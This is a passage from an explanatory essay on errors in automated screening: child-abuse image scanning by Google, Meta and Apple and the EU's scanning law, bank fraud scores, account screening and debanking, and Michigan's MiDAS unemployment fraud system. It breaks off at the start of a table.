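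Google's results in the EU suggest that other mistakes are more common than chance resemblance. In 2023 its reviewers rejected 18 of the 1,576 items that hash matching had flagged. At a rate of 1 in 50 billion, it would take about 900 billion images to produce 18 errors by chance. For comparison, Microsoft scanned 11.7 billion items worldwide that year. Google also uses other matching tools, perhaps with looser settings, and its lists may have contained pictures that did not belong there. Whatever the cause, a reviewer could find these errors by looking at the picture.

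### Guessing about new images

To find new abuse images, which are not yet on any list of known ones, companies train classifiers on past examples and use them to score pictures that no one has reviewed. Google and Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, told the European Commission that they do this.

The argument for classifiers is that a new image may show a child whom police could still rescue. Romania said it had identified no Romanian victims because most of the material was already known internationally. Of the 7,720 European accounts that Yubo suspended in 2023, two had shared known abuse images, 938 had shared new ones, and the rest had solicited or exploited children.

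Hash matching makes mistakes when two different pictures happen to have matching patterns of shading, or when someone has added the wrong picture to the list of known abuse images. A classifier can correctly detect a naked child in a picture and still wrongly flag the picture as abuse. Its false positives therefore affect people who photograph children for innocent reasons, most of them parents.

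They can also be far more numerous. The European Commission repeated a claim by Thorn, a child protection organisation that sells detection software, that its classifier could reach 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". The two figures are not equivalent, because precision also depends on how common abuse images are among the pictures scanned. Even if the classifier caught every abuse image, the figures would agree only if about 9% of those pictures were abusive. In 2023 Microsoft matched about 32,000 of 11.7 billion items, or one in 366,000. At that rate, a 0.1% false positive rate would produce 11.7 million false alarms, and fewer than 0.3% of all alarms would be right. A precision of 99% would allow only about one false alarm per 36 million innocent items. The true share of abuse images is probably higher than Microsoft's matches suggest, but it cannot be anywhere near 9%.

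A company can raise the threshold for flagging an image and have people check the images that are still flagged, but it will then miss more abuse. The error rates that companies reported to the European Commission are hard to compare because each company counted something different.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | What the company counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% | 0.54% | Hash matches that reviewers rejected |
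| Meta | 0.32% | 0.12% | Actions that Meta reversed after an appeal, as a share of all actions |
| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Grooming alarms on which moderators took no action |
| Microsoft | none | none | Too little data, it said |

Yubo's figure looks the worst and is probably the most informative, since it covers the hardest task. Meta counts an error only if the user appealed and won, so it treats anyone who gave up as correctly accused. Google gave no error rate for its classifier.

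### What the San Francisco father lost

American law requires companies to report any abuse images they find to NCMEC, but not to search for them. NCMEC works out where the user is and forwards the report to police there. The company usually also closes the user's account.

On a Friday night in February 2021, a father in San Francisco, whom the New York Times called Mark, noticed that his toddler's penis was swollen. It was during the pandemic, and a nurse asked for photos before a video consultation the next morning. The photos helped the doctor diagnose the problem, according to Kashmir Hill's August 2022 story, quoted in Daring Fireball's *Linked List* (2022). Mark's Android phone had copied them to his Google account. Two days after he took them, Google disabled the account over "harmful content", according to Newser's *Dads Took Medical Pictures of Their Sons, Lost Their Google Accounts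 Forever*. The photos were new, so no list of known images could have contained them, and a classifier must have flagged them.

Mark lost nearly a decade of emails, contacts and photos, along with his Google phone service, according to The Daily Beast's *Google Brought Cops Down on Dad Who Took Medical Pics*. That December he received copies of search warrants from the San Francisco police. An investigator had asked Google for everything it held on him, including his searches, location history, messages and files, according to the Times, as quoted in Max Frequency's *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022). The Times reported that the investigator had tried to contact Mark, but his phone number and email address no longer worked.

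The police cleared the father after a ten-month investigation, according to Koffel Law's *Google AI Technology Flags Dad Who Took Photos*. The Times found a second father in the same position, and the police had cleared him too. Google kept both accounts closed. Hasnain's *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* quotes a spokeswoman as saying the company stood by its decisions.

Police did not drop Mark's case for lack of evidence, though Google could argue that they drop some cases for that reason, and that restoring the account whenever police drop a case would readmit some abusers. In Mark's case, the police had his whole account and an explanation that a doctor could confirm, which is more than Google's reviewers are likely to have had. Google told the Commission that in 2023 people checked all suspected new material before the company reported any. If it already did so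 in 2021, a reviewer saw a close-up of a child's genitals without the nurse's request and confirmed the software's flag.

The case does badly on all four tests for a gatekeeper. Mark could open an account elsewhere, but he could not take his old address or the photos in the closed account with him. The police acted on Google's report and had the most evidence, but they had no power to reverse its decision. As Stratechery's *Rights, Laws, and Google* points out, Mark had technically agreed to the scanning, but only as part of a very long set of terms.

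### Wrongful bans on Instagram and Facebook

Meta kept scanning automatically for child sexual exploitation when it scaled back its other filters in January 2025. By that summer, tens of thousands of people were complaining that it had banned them by mistake, often under its child abuse rules, according to BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*. More than 500 of them contacted the BBC. One was Yassmine Boussihmed, a 26-year-old Dutch woman who lost her dress shop's account, which had more than 5,000 followers (CTV News' *Meta accounts being disabled for unclear reasons*). Meta cited the same rules when it disabled the account of a California nurse who worked in a children's intensive care unit, according to a local television report in the AI Incident Database.

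Meta admitted that it had wrongly banned some Facebook Groups in June but denied any wider problem, according to Slashdot's summary of the BBC's reporting. Meta often reversed bans after the BBC asked about them. Boussihmed got her accounts back that way, but Meta suspended her personal one again five minutes later. A man named Faisal, whose account Meta also restored, still worried that the ban might come up in a background check (RTC 89FM). Users whose accounts are restored have no way of knowing who else received the accusation.

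Meta said that people and software enforced its rules together and that it had removed 635,000 accounts in July, according to The Annapurna Express' *Meta faces backlash over erroneous Instagram and Facebook bans*. At its reported European error rate for 2024, about 760 of those removals would be mistakes; at 1%, 6,350 would be. More than 36,000 people signed a petition about the bans, but signatures and complaints can't show how many bans were mistaken, because people who break the rules also complain and some petitioners had lost accounts for other reasons. The reversals after press inquiries are better evidence, and they show that Meta's ordinary appeals had failed to correct bans that the company overturned when it looked again.

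The complaints continued after Meta promised to improve account recovery. Some months after a first report in December, Boston 25 News' *‘More than devastating’* reported that more people had come forward, including a great-grandmother in Danvers, Massachusetts.

### How many reports police can use

NCMEC received 31.9 million reports worldwide in 2022, 35.9 million in 2023 and 19.9 million in 2024. These totals combine reports of pictures that thousands of people forwarded in disgust with reports that can lead to a child in danger.

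The best-known attempt to sort these reports comes from Ireland. Irish police told the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, that they had received 4,192 reports from NCMEC in 2020. They confirmed 852 as child abuse material, or about 20%, and judged 409 suitable for investigation. In another 471, about 11%, people had been wrongly reported for material that was not child abuse, including images of children playing on a beach. The remaining 2,900 or so were in neither group, so the figures do not support the common claim that 80% of the reports were false alarms.

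By 2024 Irish police were receiving 13,334 reports a year. For that year Belgium told the European Commission only how many usable reports it received, which was 4,284. NCMEC counted 26,752 reports concerning Belgium that year, so perhaps one in six was usable. No other EU country said how many of its reports were usable, but some gave figures for what the reports led to.

| 2024 | Reports received | Children identified | Legal outcome |
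|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 18,276 | 6 | 334 convictions |
| Denmark | 10,918 | 105 | 44 convictions |
| Ireland | 13,334 | 73 | 72 charges and summonses |
| Sweden | 23,834 | 118 | 14 convictions |

These numbers are hard to interpret because several reports may concern one user, trials take years, and Austria's convictions may include cases that had nothing to do with scanning. Denmark opened 2,097 cases in 2024, about one for every five reports. Sweden ran a national operation in 2023 to work through reports that its police had set aside, some dating from 2018. At that point, detecting more images would have lengthened the backlog unless the police also hired more investigators.

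EU countries reported identifying 22,473 child victims in 2024, but Germany accounted for 19,344 of them and did not separate children whom police found through scanning from those who came forward themselves or whose cases did not involve the internet. The Commission concluded that nobody could calculate the total from these data or clearly link convictions to companies' reports, though it inferred that scanning had helped to identify a significant number of victims.

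Conviction figures give a minimum for the number of offenders caught through scanning. Sweden and Estonia, which count only convictions that came from NCMEC reports, recorded 232 and 18 between 2022 and 2024. The two countries have about 12 million inhabitants between them, so if courts elsewhere convicted people at a similar rate, scanning led to several thousand convictions across the EU in those three years. That is a substantial benefit, and some of those offenders would probably have gone on abusing children. Scanning also removes copies of images whose circulation keeps hurting the people in them, a benefit these statistics don't measure.

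### Apple's plan to search on the phone

Google scanned photos that had reached its own servers. In August 2021 Apple proposed to start the search on the customer's phone. Before a photo went to iCloud, Apple's online storage service, the phone would use software called NeuralHash to compute a hash of the photo and compare it with the hashes of known abuse images. Apple would be able to read the results only after about 30 matches on one account. An employee would then look at the matching pictures and, if they showed abuse, report the customer to NCMEC.

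The requirement for 30 matches dealt well with chance errors. Suppose one innocent photo in a million matches by accident and a customer has 10,000 photos. The expected number of false matches is $\lambda = 0.01$, so about 1% of customers would have at least one. The probability of 30 or more is roughly

$$\frac{\lambda^{30}}{30!} = \frac{0.01^{30}}{30!} \approx 4 \times 10^{-93}$$

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but a burst of near-identical photos could break that assumption. Apple gave a more cautious figure of one wrongly flagged account in a trillion per year. Mark's photos would have matched nothing, because Apple did not plan to use a classifier for this search.

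Most critics worried more about the list than about accuracy. If someone changed the list, the phone could search for banned political pictures without any change to the code. Apple promised to refuse if governments demanded this, but customers could not have checked what each hash stood for. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), security researchers argued that year that searching on the device amounts to bulk interception spread across every phone. Others soon produced pairs of unrelated images with the same NeuralHash, so an opponent might be able to set off alarms by planting innocent-looking pictures on someone else's phone.

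Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. Critics feared function creep, meaning that the system might later be used for other purposes. If Apple's system had worked as described, it would have made fewer false accusations than the one Google was already running.

### Europe's temporary permission

In the EU, companies need legal permission to scan private messages. The ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of communications, and since December 2020 it has covered messaging apps and webmail. A temporary exemption in 2021 let companies keep scanning voluntarily for child abuse images, and the EU later extended it to 3 April 2026.

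Negotiations on a further extension of the ePrivacy exemption reached an impasse on 16 March, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026). The Parliament then rejected automated checks of unknown material by a single vote, according to a campaigner's account in Tsai's *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (2025, later updated). The exemption lapsed, and Europol's director, Catherine de Bolle, expressed grave concern about the effect on investigations (Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*).

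In July the EU adopted a replacement, the *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which runs until 3 April 2028. It allows both hash matching and classifiers but excludes audio and end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. A person must confirm any suspected new abuse image or grooming before the company reports it. When a company removes a user's content or blocks their account, it must tell them how to complain to the company, to a data protection authority and to a court. Going to court is slow, and none of the five companies that reported on 2023 and 2024 knew of a user who had done so. The regulation covers only messaging and email, so it doesn't apply to a photo backup like Mark's.

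The EU has been debating the permanent law since May 2022, when the European Commission proposed letting authorities order companies to scan for child abuse images, even in encrypted services. EU governments dropped compulsory scanning from their position in November 2025. Talks at the end of September 2026 ended without agreement on private chats, Rudl reported in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (2026).

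At least nine governments want companies to be allowed to search voluntarily for known images, new images and grooming, according to a German diplomatic cable described in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control*. The Parliament wants to allow searches only of specific users, with prior approval and for known images only. Its version would spare parents like Mark, and nearly everyone else, from being searched. It would also rule out searches for new images, which may show a child still in danger, unless police already had a suspect. Breyer's *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026) publicised an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, signed by nearly 600 scientists.

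Encryption may matter more than either position. Chat, messaging and email services accounted for about 1,015,000 of NCMEC's reports concerning the EU in 2022 and 344,000 in 2024. NCMEC attributes the worldwide fall in reports partly to services that adopted end-to-end encryption and stopped searching. Negotiators had provisionally agreed to exempt encrypted messages from scanning. But *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reported on 2 December that Ireland, which chairs the governments' side, had proposed deleting the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could permit searches on the device before encryption. Apple had also planned to start its searches on the device. The negotiators were due to finish on 8 December. If they fail, the temporary law stays in force until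 April 2028.

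## Card fraud scores and bank account screening

Mark lost his email account after Google's classifier flagged a few of his photos. Banks had begun using trained classifiers to judge customers' payments almost thirty years earlier, in 1992, and for a long time a mistake usually meant an awkward minute at a till. Banks now also rely on automated alerts and shared records when deciding who may open or keep an account.

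### How Falcon scored a payment

In the early 1990s, counterfeiters were defeating the physical security features on payment cards, according to *Evolution of Fraud Analytics* (Horan, 2014), written for FICO. HNC Software of San Diego introduced Falcon, which FICO now sells, in September 1992. It ran on the card issuer's own computers and estimated the probability of fraud each time a customer tried to pay. According to HNC (1993), it did this by comparing the payment with the cardholder's purchase patterns and the latest fraud trends.

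Falcon used a neural network, a program that passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights and adds the results. Engineers train the network on past payments that issuers know to be fraudulent or honest, adjusting the weights until fraud gets high scores and honest payments get low ones.

A $400 camera is an ordinary purchase for a customer who buys electronics every month. If the card has bought only petrol and groceries for two years, and was used for $1 of petrol in another city twenty minutes before the camera purchase, it looks as if a thief has tested a stolen card and found that it works. A fixed rule against cameras over $300 would treat both purchases alike, but the account's history distinguishes them. Using that history also makes evasion harder, because a thief has to know how the owner shops to avoid detection.

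An issuer could respond to a high score by phoning the customer, refusing the payment or blocking the account. American Banker's *Neural network proves potent ally in war against credit card fraud* described the results at two banks in 1993. Mellon Bank used a rival to Falcon made by a company called Nestor. Its investigators made fewer follow-up calls but found four cases of fraud a day, up from about one a week. Flagged accounts had stayed blocked for 11 days before the bank assigned an investigator, and the new system cut this to two, which helped honest customers as well as the bank. Colonial National Bank, which used Falcon, reduced its losses from counterfeits and from cards that never reached their owners by as much as half.

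By the late 1990s, 16 of the world's 25 largest card issuers used Falcon, according to American Banker's *Card Briefs*. In 2001 HNC's products helped to screen 85% of American credit card transactions (CU Times' *Major Vendor Now Bids to Throw Neural Net Over Money Launderers* (2001)). Falcon now covers more than 4 billion cards, and over 10,000 institutions contribute data to it, according to FICO's figures in Banking Day's *AI-Driven Defence*. Each issuer chooses its own threshold, but a customer who changes banks after repeated refused payments may well be scored by the same vendor's model at the new bank.

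Early on, HNC also built a component named Reason Reporter, which gave the bank's analysts reasons for each score, according to FICO's *Explainable AI in Fraud Detection*. The customer at the till did not see these reasons.

### Who pays for a wrong refusal

An issuer that knows the probability of fraud still has to decide how high is too high. Let $p$ be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, $L$ the loss if the issuer approves a fraudulent payment, and $C$ the cost of refusing an honest one. Approving the payment costs $pL$ on average, and refusing it costs $(1-p)C$. Refusing is cheaper when

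$$pL > (1-p)C, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{C}{L+C}$$

If a fraud costs the bank $200 and a wrong refusal costs it $20 in phone calls, lost fees and annoyed customers, the bank minimizes its own losses by refusing any payment with more than about a 9% (20/220) chance of being fraudulent. About ten in eleven payments that score just above this cut-off are honest.

But a wrong refusal also harms the customer, who may miss a train or leave a pharmacy without medicine. If that harm averages $180, the full cost of a wrong refusal is $200 and the cut-off rises to 200/400, or 50%. A bank that counts only its own costs will therefore refuse payments with a 9% to 50% chance of being fraudulent, when it ought to approve them. For example, it will refuse a payment with a 20% chance of being fraudulent.

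| | Approve all 1,000 | Refuse all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud losses (200 payments at $200) | $40,000 | $0 |
| Bank's cost of wrong refusals (800 at $20) | $0 | $16,000 |
| Customers' cost of wrong refusals (800 at $180) | $0 | $144,000 |
| Total | $40,000 | $160,000 |

The bank saves $24,000 by refusing them all, while the bank and its customers together are $120,000 worse off.

The figure of $180 is invented, and the real harm varies a great deal. A customer who takes another card from the same wallet may lose only $1 worth of time, so the right cut-off for that customer is about 9.5%, almost exactly the bank's threshold. That threshold is badly wrong for people with only one card. American law makes the imbalance worse. It limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card charges to $50, which is a good protection and leaves issuers bearing much of the cost of fraud, but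 no similar rule makes them pay for a wrong refusal. Competition makes up for some of this, since customers whose card keeps failing will use a different one, but a government that scores benefit claims doesn't face that pressure.

The issuer can also ask the customer, as Mellon's investigators did by telephone. Suppose a text message costs $2, including the cost of the delay, and the reply is always truthful. Asking then costs less than approving the payment if the chance of fraud is above 1%. It costs less than refusing if the chance is below 90%, counting only the bank's costs, or below 99%, counting the customer's too. The bank and its customers would disagree only about payments with a 90% to 99% chance of fraud. Replies are not always reliable, because thieves trick people into confirming payments or take over their phone numbers, but asking still removes most of the disagreement.

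Asking customers to confirm a payment also produces better data. Chen Zamir complained that blocked payments generate almost no feedback. A customer who answers "yes, that was me" tells the issuer that the payment was legitimate. Without such replies, an issuer cannot count its false positives accurately. Issuers in the United States don't have to publish an estimate either, so the public has no official rate of wrongly declined payments to compare with fraud losses.

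### ChexSystems and the bounced cheque

ChexSystems collects reports from banks about customers who bounced cheques, left overdrafts unpaid or abused their accounts. Banks can check these reports when someone applies for an account. A report stays on file for five years, according to Black Enterprise.

Bank account screening was meant to keep out serial fraudsters. By 2014, it had in effect shut more than a million Americans out of the big banks because they had overdrawn an account or bounced a cheque, according to the New York Times' *Bank Account Screening Tool Is Scrutinized as Excessive* (2014). Banks were treating past trouble as a predictor of future trouble, even for people whom nobody suspected of fraud.

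The banks had a reasonable argument. Mondaq's *A consumer reporting agency may collect and compile this information* points out that a bank may not want a customer with a history of writing bad cheques and not paying the fees. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American deposits, held that each bank decides for itself how to evaluate an applicant's report, much as lenders do with a credit history.

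Under the cost rule, this discretion works against poor applicants in particular, and a bank can turn most of them away without disliking poor people. Suppose an unpaid overdraft costs the bank $300. If it expects to earn $30 from a small account, it should refuse anyone whose chance of defaulting exceeds 30/330, or 9%. If it expects to earn $3,000 from a wealthier applicant with the same record, the cut-off is 91%.

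People without an account pay to cash their wages. The New York Attorney General's release *A.G. Schneiderman Announces Commitment by Capital One to Expand Access* (2014) cited a 2010 study which found that more than 825,000 adults in New York City had no bank account. Residents of Jamaica in Queens and Melrose in the Bronx spent over $19 million a year on cheque-cashing fees. Many of these people had no account for reasons unrelated to ChexSystems, so the figures show the cost of exclusion but not how much exclusion the database caused.

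Schneiderman had written to six banks in 2013 about their use of such databases, and was also concerned that identity theft victims' files could contain somebody else's bad cheques (American Banker's *Capital One Agrees to Limit Use of Customer-Screening Databases*). Three banks signed agreements with his office.

| Bank | Announced | What it agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| Capital One | June 2014 | Use ChexSystems only to detect past fraud, by the end of 2014 |
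| Citibank | January 2015 | Stop rejecting people for isolated or minor errors, such as debts they had since paid |
| Santander | February 2015 | Overhaul its screening so that thousands more people could open accounts by 30 September 2015 |

The terms for Capital One come from Bloomberg Law's *New York A.G., Capital One Narrow Screening Criteria for Checking Account Applications* (2014), and those for Citibank from CU Times' *Citibank Revamps ChexSystems Screening* (2015). The three banks together had 613 branches in New York State and 2,822 nationwide, according to the Santander announcement, which a Long Island news site published as *Schneiderman*.

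The agreements did not require ChexSystems to delete anything. The banks kept checking the same files for fraud but stopped using them to predict whether an applicant would be a costly customer. This narrower use is the opposite of function creep, and an attorney general had to secure it one bank at a time. Most of the country's other banks also used ChexSystems or something like it, and remained free to refuse people over a bounced cheque. A bank that worries about overdrafts can offer an account that rejects any payment the balance won't cover, which makes most of the old record irrelevant.

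### What the Fair Credit Reporting Act covers

Applicants did have some legal protection. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 places duties on companies that compile files on people for banks, landlords or employers. If a bank refuses an account because of a ChexSystems report, it must notify the applicant and name the company that supplied the report. The applicant then has 60 days to request a free copy and can dispute any errors in it. The company normally has 30 days to investigate, and must correct or delete what it cannot verify.

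This is much more than a Gmail sender or a suspended Instagram user gets. It works well for victims of identity theft, because the entry is false and they can say why. A dispute is useless to someone who did bounce a $40 cheque four years ago, because the entry is accurate. The act regulates the accuracy of the file, but a bank can still refuse someone over an accurate $40 entry.

Card scores mostly fall outside it. The act's definition of a consumer report excludes an issuer's approval of a particular card purchase, and also information about a company's own dealings with its customer. So a person whose card fails at the till has no right under the act to see the Falcon score or to dispute the reasons that the analyst can read. The same exclusion lets a bank close an account on the strength of its own monitoring without sending the notice it would owe a rejected applicant. (European lawmakers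 left a similar gap when they exempted fraud detection from the AI Act's strict rules on credit scoring.)

Even where the act applies, it depends on people using it. Background checks come under the same law, and many of the people in Lageson's study of those checks gave up on correcting their records.

### From a money-laundering alert to a closed account

HNC announced Falcon for Money Laundering on the morning of 11 September 2001. The company had drug dealers in mind, its officials told CU Times that October, but the attacks that day changed what banks and governments were looking for.

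Money laundering is harder for a classifier to detect than card fraud. When cardholders complain about purchases they didn't make, their complaints become training labels. Laundering produces no such complaints, and banks that report their suspicions to the government seldom learn whether they were right, so they have little data for correcting their software.

American banks must watch for suspicious transactions and report them to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, in a suspicious activity report (SAR). Monitoring software typically starts the process. It might flag a customer who makes a series of cash deposits just under $10,000, because banks must report cash deposits over that amount and launderers split their cash to avoid the report. A restaurant owner who deposits $9,000 in cash from sales every Friday produces the same pattern. An analyst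 reviews the alert and files a SAR if the deposits still seem suspicious.

Subject to Inquiry's *Talk to Your Customers* (2026) notes that filing a report doesn't oblige the bank to do anything to the account. But bank examiners have long expected banks to set criteria for closing accounts after repeated reports, and the cost rule also favors closing them. The bank now risks a share of a possible fine and years of closer supervision, rather than $200. If it estimates that loss at $10,000 for a real launderer and earns $100 from an ordinary account, the cut-off is 100/10,100, or about 1%. At that cut-off, the bank would close 99 honest accounts to get rid of one launderer, and its calculation would leave out their owners' losses.

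The restaurant owner may then get a letter from the bank ending the relationship without giving a reason. Banks usually explain that confidentiality rules prevent them from saying more. It is a crime to reveal, without authorisation, a SAR or information that would show one exists. Morrison Foerster's *Regulators Clarify* (2026) says the rule exists because a suspect who hears of a report may destroy evidence, move the money or flee, and because banks may hesitate to file reports if the reports leak.

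Banks may tell customers more about fraud investigations than their silence suggests. On 2 September 2026, FinCEN and the four federal agencies that supervise banks and credit unions set out the limits in their *Joint Statement on SAR Confidentiality* (2026). Commenters on a 2025 inquiry into payment fraud had asked how a bank could keep a customer informed about an investigation that might end in a SAR and a closed account. Banks must keep the existence of a SAR secret, but Banking Dive quotes the regulators as saying that they may discuss "the underlying facts, transactions, and documents" with the customer concerned. A bank may tell a customer that it closed an account over suspected fraud, and may ask where money came from. According to Morrison Foerster, that holds even if a well-informed customer could guess from the conversation that a SAR exists.

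The bank could have asked the restaurant owner about the Friday deposits, and the till receipts might have settled the matter. But a launderer can also prepare a story, and a question about deposits may prompt them to move the money. For that reason an analyst may prefer to keep quiet in a serious case, though the risk does not justify silence about every closure.

The statement created no new duty, and Morrison Foerster warned that it offers no safe harbour, so a bank could still be punished for explaining too much. A bank can avoid that risk by saying nothing, which leaves the customer without a reason. Pratt (2026) argued in *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure* that regulators should make explanations compulsory. Such a rule could protect secrecy better than the present discretion does. When a bank explains most closures but not all, its silence about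 the rest suggests a SAR. Under a compulsory rule, every customer would get the facts behind the decision, so a customer with a SAR would get the same kind of letter as everyone else.

### The debanking order

The argument over closures became political under the name "debanking", which usually means refusing or closing an account because of the customer's politics, religion or lawful line of business. President Trump signed an executive order on debanking on 7 August 2025 (text in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*). He directed regulators to remove "reputational risk", the risk of bad publicity from an unpopular customer, from their guidance and examination manuals, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). He also told them to review banks' past and current policies and impose remedies, including fines, according to Texas Bankers Association's *Trump signs executive order to curb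 de-banking practices*.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, examined the nine largest. In its preliminary findings, OCC (2025) reported that between 2020 and 2023 these banks restricted services to whole sectors or required extra approvals for them. These sectors included Arctic oil, coal, firearms, private prisons, payday lenders, tobacco, adult entertainment and digital assets. One bank restricted businesses for "activities that, while not illegal, are contrary to [the bank's] values". Under some policies, negative press coverage could trigger a closer review of an individual customer.

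The OCC published its final report on 14 October 2026. After going through nearly 100,000 complaints and about 50,000 documents, it concluded that all nine banks had debanking policies at some time between 2020 and September 2025 (*OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026)). *Top regulator says big banks rejected customers over politics* (Brown, 2026) describes several of the cases. PNC refused a credit line to a media company in 2021 after employees objected to its conservative owners. One critic called the owners' views "very contrary to PNC's beliefs/values". JPMorgan Chase repeatedly turned down a conservative retailer, and employees later edited internal records to remove references to its politics. Capital One refused organisations that supported abortion rights as well as a gun rights group.

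Jonathan Gould, the head of the OCC, called this "irrefutable evidence" of discrimination. The banks' own documents are strong evidence in the named cases, and the altered records at JPMorgan are hard to explain innocently. The OCC was carrying out an order from a president who had already accused the banks, but it also published cases with liberal victims, which makes the findings more credible. The findings don't show how common the practice was. The OCC acknowledged that it could not comprehensively measure debanking or what it cost customers, and some of its cases don't prove discrimination. For example, TD Bank's staff had worried about an anti-immigration group's views, but the group withdrew its loan application because it did not qualify.

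Gould also said at a press conference in Kentucky that the restrictions began as executives' decisions about disfavoured industries and turned into "institutionalized and opaque bureaucracies" whose staff could cut people off, or put so many procedures in their way that the result was the same (*OCC Comptroller Gould* (2026)).

### The banks' reply, and the closures it leaves out

JPMorgan told Brown that its policies prohibit political and religious discrimination and that it had improved its practices. It also agreed with the administration that years of regulatory scrutiny had made the industry too cautious. The Bank Policy Institute, which spoke for several of the other banks, supported efforts to prevent discrimination and welcomed supervision that concentrates on "material financial risk". The banks' position is awkward because regulators used to ask them about reputation. Winston &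 Strawn's *OCC Releases Preliminary Findings From Debanking Investigation* describes how the administration now uses executive orders, agency bulletins and investigations against what it calls politicised debanking. Spencer Fane's *The Debanking Minefield* (2026) says that banking in the United States has mainly been a matter of contract, which either side may decline.

Regulators have since changed their own conduct more than banks' legal duties. In April 2026, the OCC and the FDIC barred themselves from criticising a bank over reputation risk or pressing it to close accounts because of a customer's views or lawful but disfavoured business (OCC's *Prohibition on Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026)). Banks may still consider their own reputations. In March, Andrew Ferguson of the FTC sent warning letters to PayPal, Stripe, Visa and Mastercard. He had written to Google about Gmail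 the year before.

Under these measures, examiners no longer criticize a bank for keeping an unpopular customer, and turning one away may bring an investigation. This should help a coal company or a gun shop, but probably not the restaurant owner with the Friday deposits, because banks still face penalties for missing a money launderer and no regulator will suspect that the account was closed for political reasons.

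It is also hard for outsiders to tell the two kinds of case apart. Banks often attributed their limits on digital assets to concerns about financial crime. The OCC accepted that money-laundering rules can justify refusing a customer, but warned that a bank could use them as a "pretext". Checking for a pretext requires comparing the stated reason with what the bank actually suspected. If the bank filed a SAR, it is not allowed to show the report to the customer, so a customer who suspects a pretext would have to rely on a regulator to check.

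The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) announced its own action on debanking within a day of the OCC's report, one of the bureau's few enforcement moves under the administration, according to Compliance Week's *CFPB targets debanking practices after OCC report* (2026). Law360's *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test* questioned whether the bureau had the authority to act, and whether the effort fitted its promise to avoid "novel legal theories". Gould doubted that the banks' reforms would be enough and said the OCC would consider further changes to the rules for the largest banks.

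## Welfare fraud detection in Michigan and the Netherlands

People who lose a job in Michigan can claim unemployment benefits only from the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency, and Dutch parents who need help with childcare costs also depend on a single office, whereas a customer whose bank closes an account can usually try another bank. The Michigan agency can also take what it thinks a person owes out of wages and tax refunds. Each agency started using a new automated anti-fraud system in 2013, and each wrongly accused tens of thousands of people, though the software played a much larger part in Michigan.

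### How MiDAS decided that someone had lied

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) cost $52 million, according to Bridge Michigan (2024), and went live in October 2013. Five claimants later sued agency staff and the companies that had helped to build it. A 2020 ruling in their case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, sets out how the system handled a claim:

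1. MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported with what the claimant had reported, and flagged any discrepancy. Staff could open a case too.
2. It sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer online or 14 days on paper.
3. If no answer came in time, it concluded that the claimant had knowingly misled the agency. Certain answers led to the same conclusion, even if the claimant also said that any false information was unintentional.
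4. It issued notices, usually at night, that demanded the overpaid benefits and a penalty of up to four times that amount.
5. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, it sent a demand for payment and then had the federal and state tax authorities divert the claimant's refunds. If that didn't cover the debt, the agency took money from the claimant's wages.

Patti Jo Cahoo drew benefits in the first half of 2013 and had agreed to receive messages online. Her former employer said she had quit, which would have made her ineligible. In May 2014, ten months after her last payment, MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her account. It included no warning that the agency would treat silence as fraud. She didn't answer, and a year later the agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty. She admitted deleting the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming benefits.

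Fraud requires intent to deceive, and the court found that MiDAS could not judge intent. Kristen Mendyk had misreported her wages, by her account mistakenly, and the questionnaire about it went to an address she had left. The agency took $5,983.71 from her refunds and wages between May 2014 and July 2016, while the post office was returning some of the agency's letters as undeliverable. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the decisions in her case, but the log used the word "batch", which marked an automatic step, for changes made seconds apart between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

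### Wages spread over thirteen weeks

Many of the discrepancies came from the way the agency calculated weekly wages. Employers reported wages by the quarter, while claimants reported them by the week. When the agency had no weekly breakdown, it divided the quarter's wages evenly across the weeks.

Suppose a worker earns $1,300 a week for six weeks, loses the job, and claims benefits for the other seven weeks of the quarter, correctly reporting no wages. The employer reports $7,800. Averaged over the quarter's 13 weeks, that is $600 a week, so the worker seems to have hidden $600 in each of the seven weeks on benefits. Khadija Cole, another of the five claimants, received a notice stating that she had earned $733.45 every week from April to June 2014.

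CSG Government Solutions, a Chicago consultancy, had recommended spreading the wages when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied credible figures. It also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination" because they thought it too punitive, though that reluctance had been an unintended safeguard. CSG did advise the agency to have an examiner review each decision the software proposed and to make clear to claimants that the form was mandatory, but the agency did neither. Even under CSG's plan, examiners would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with the software but not to agree with it.

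### How many of the findings were wrong

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state checked 22,427 of them and found that 93% of the automatic findings were wrong (Associated Press, 2017). The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published its full results in August 2017, in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*. They covered 49,910 people, some of whom had more than one case.

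| Review | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
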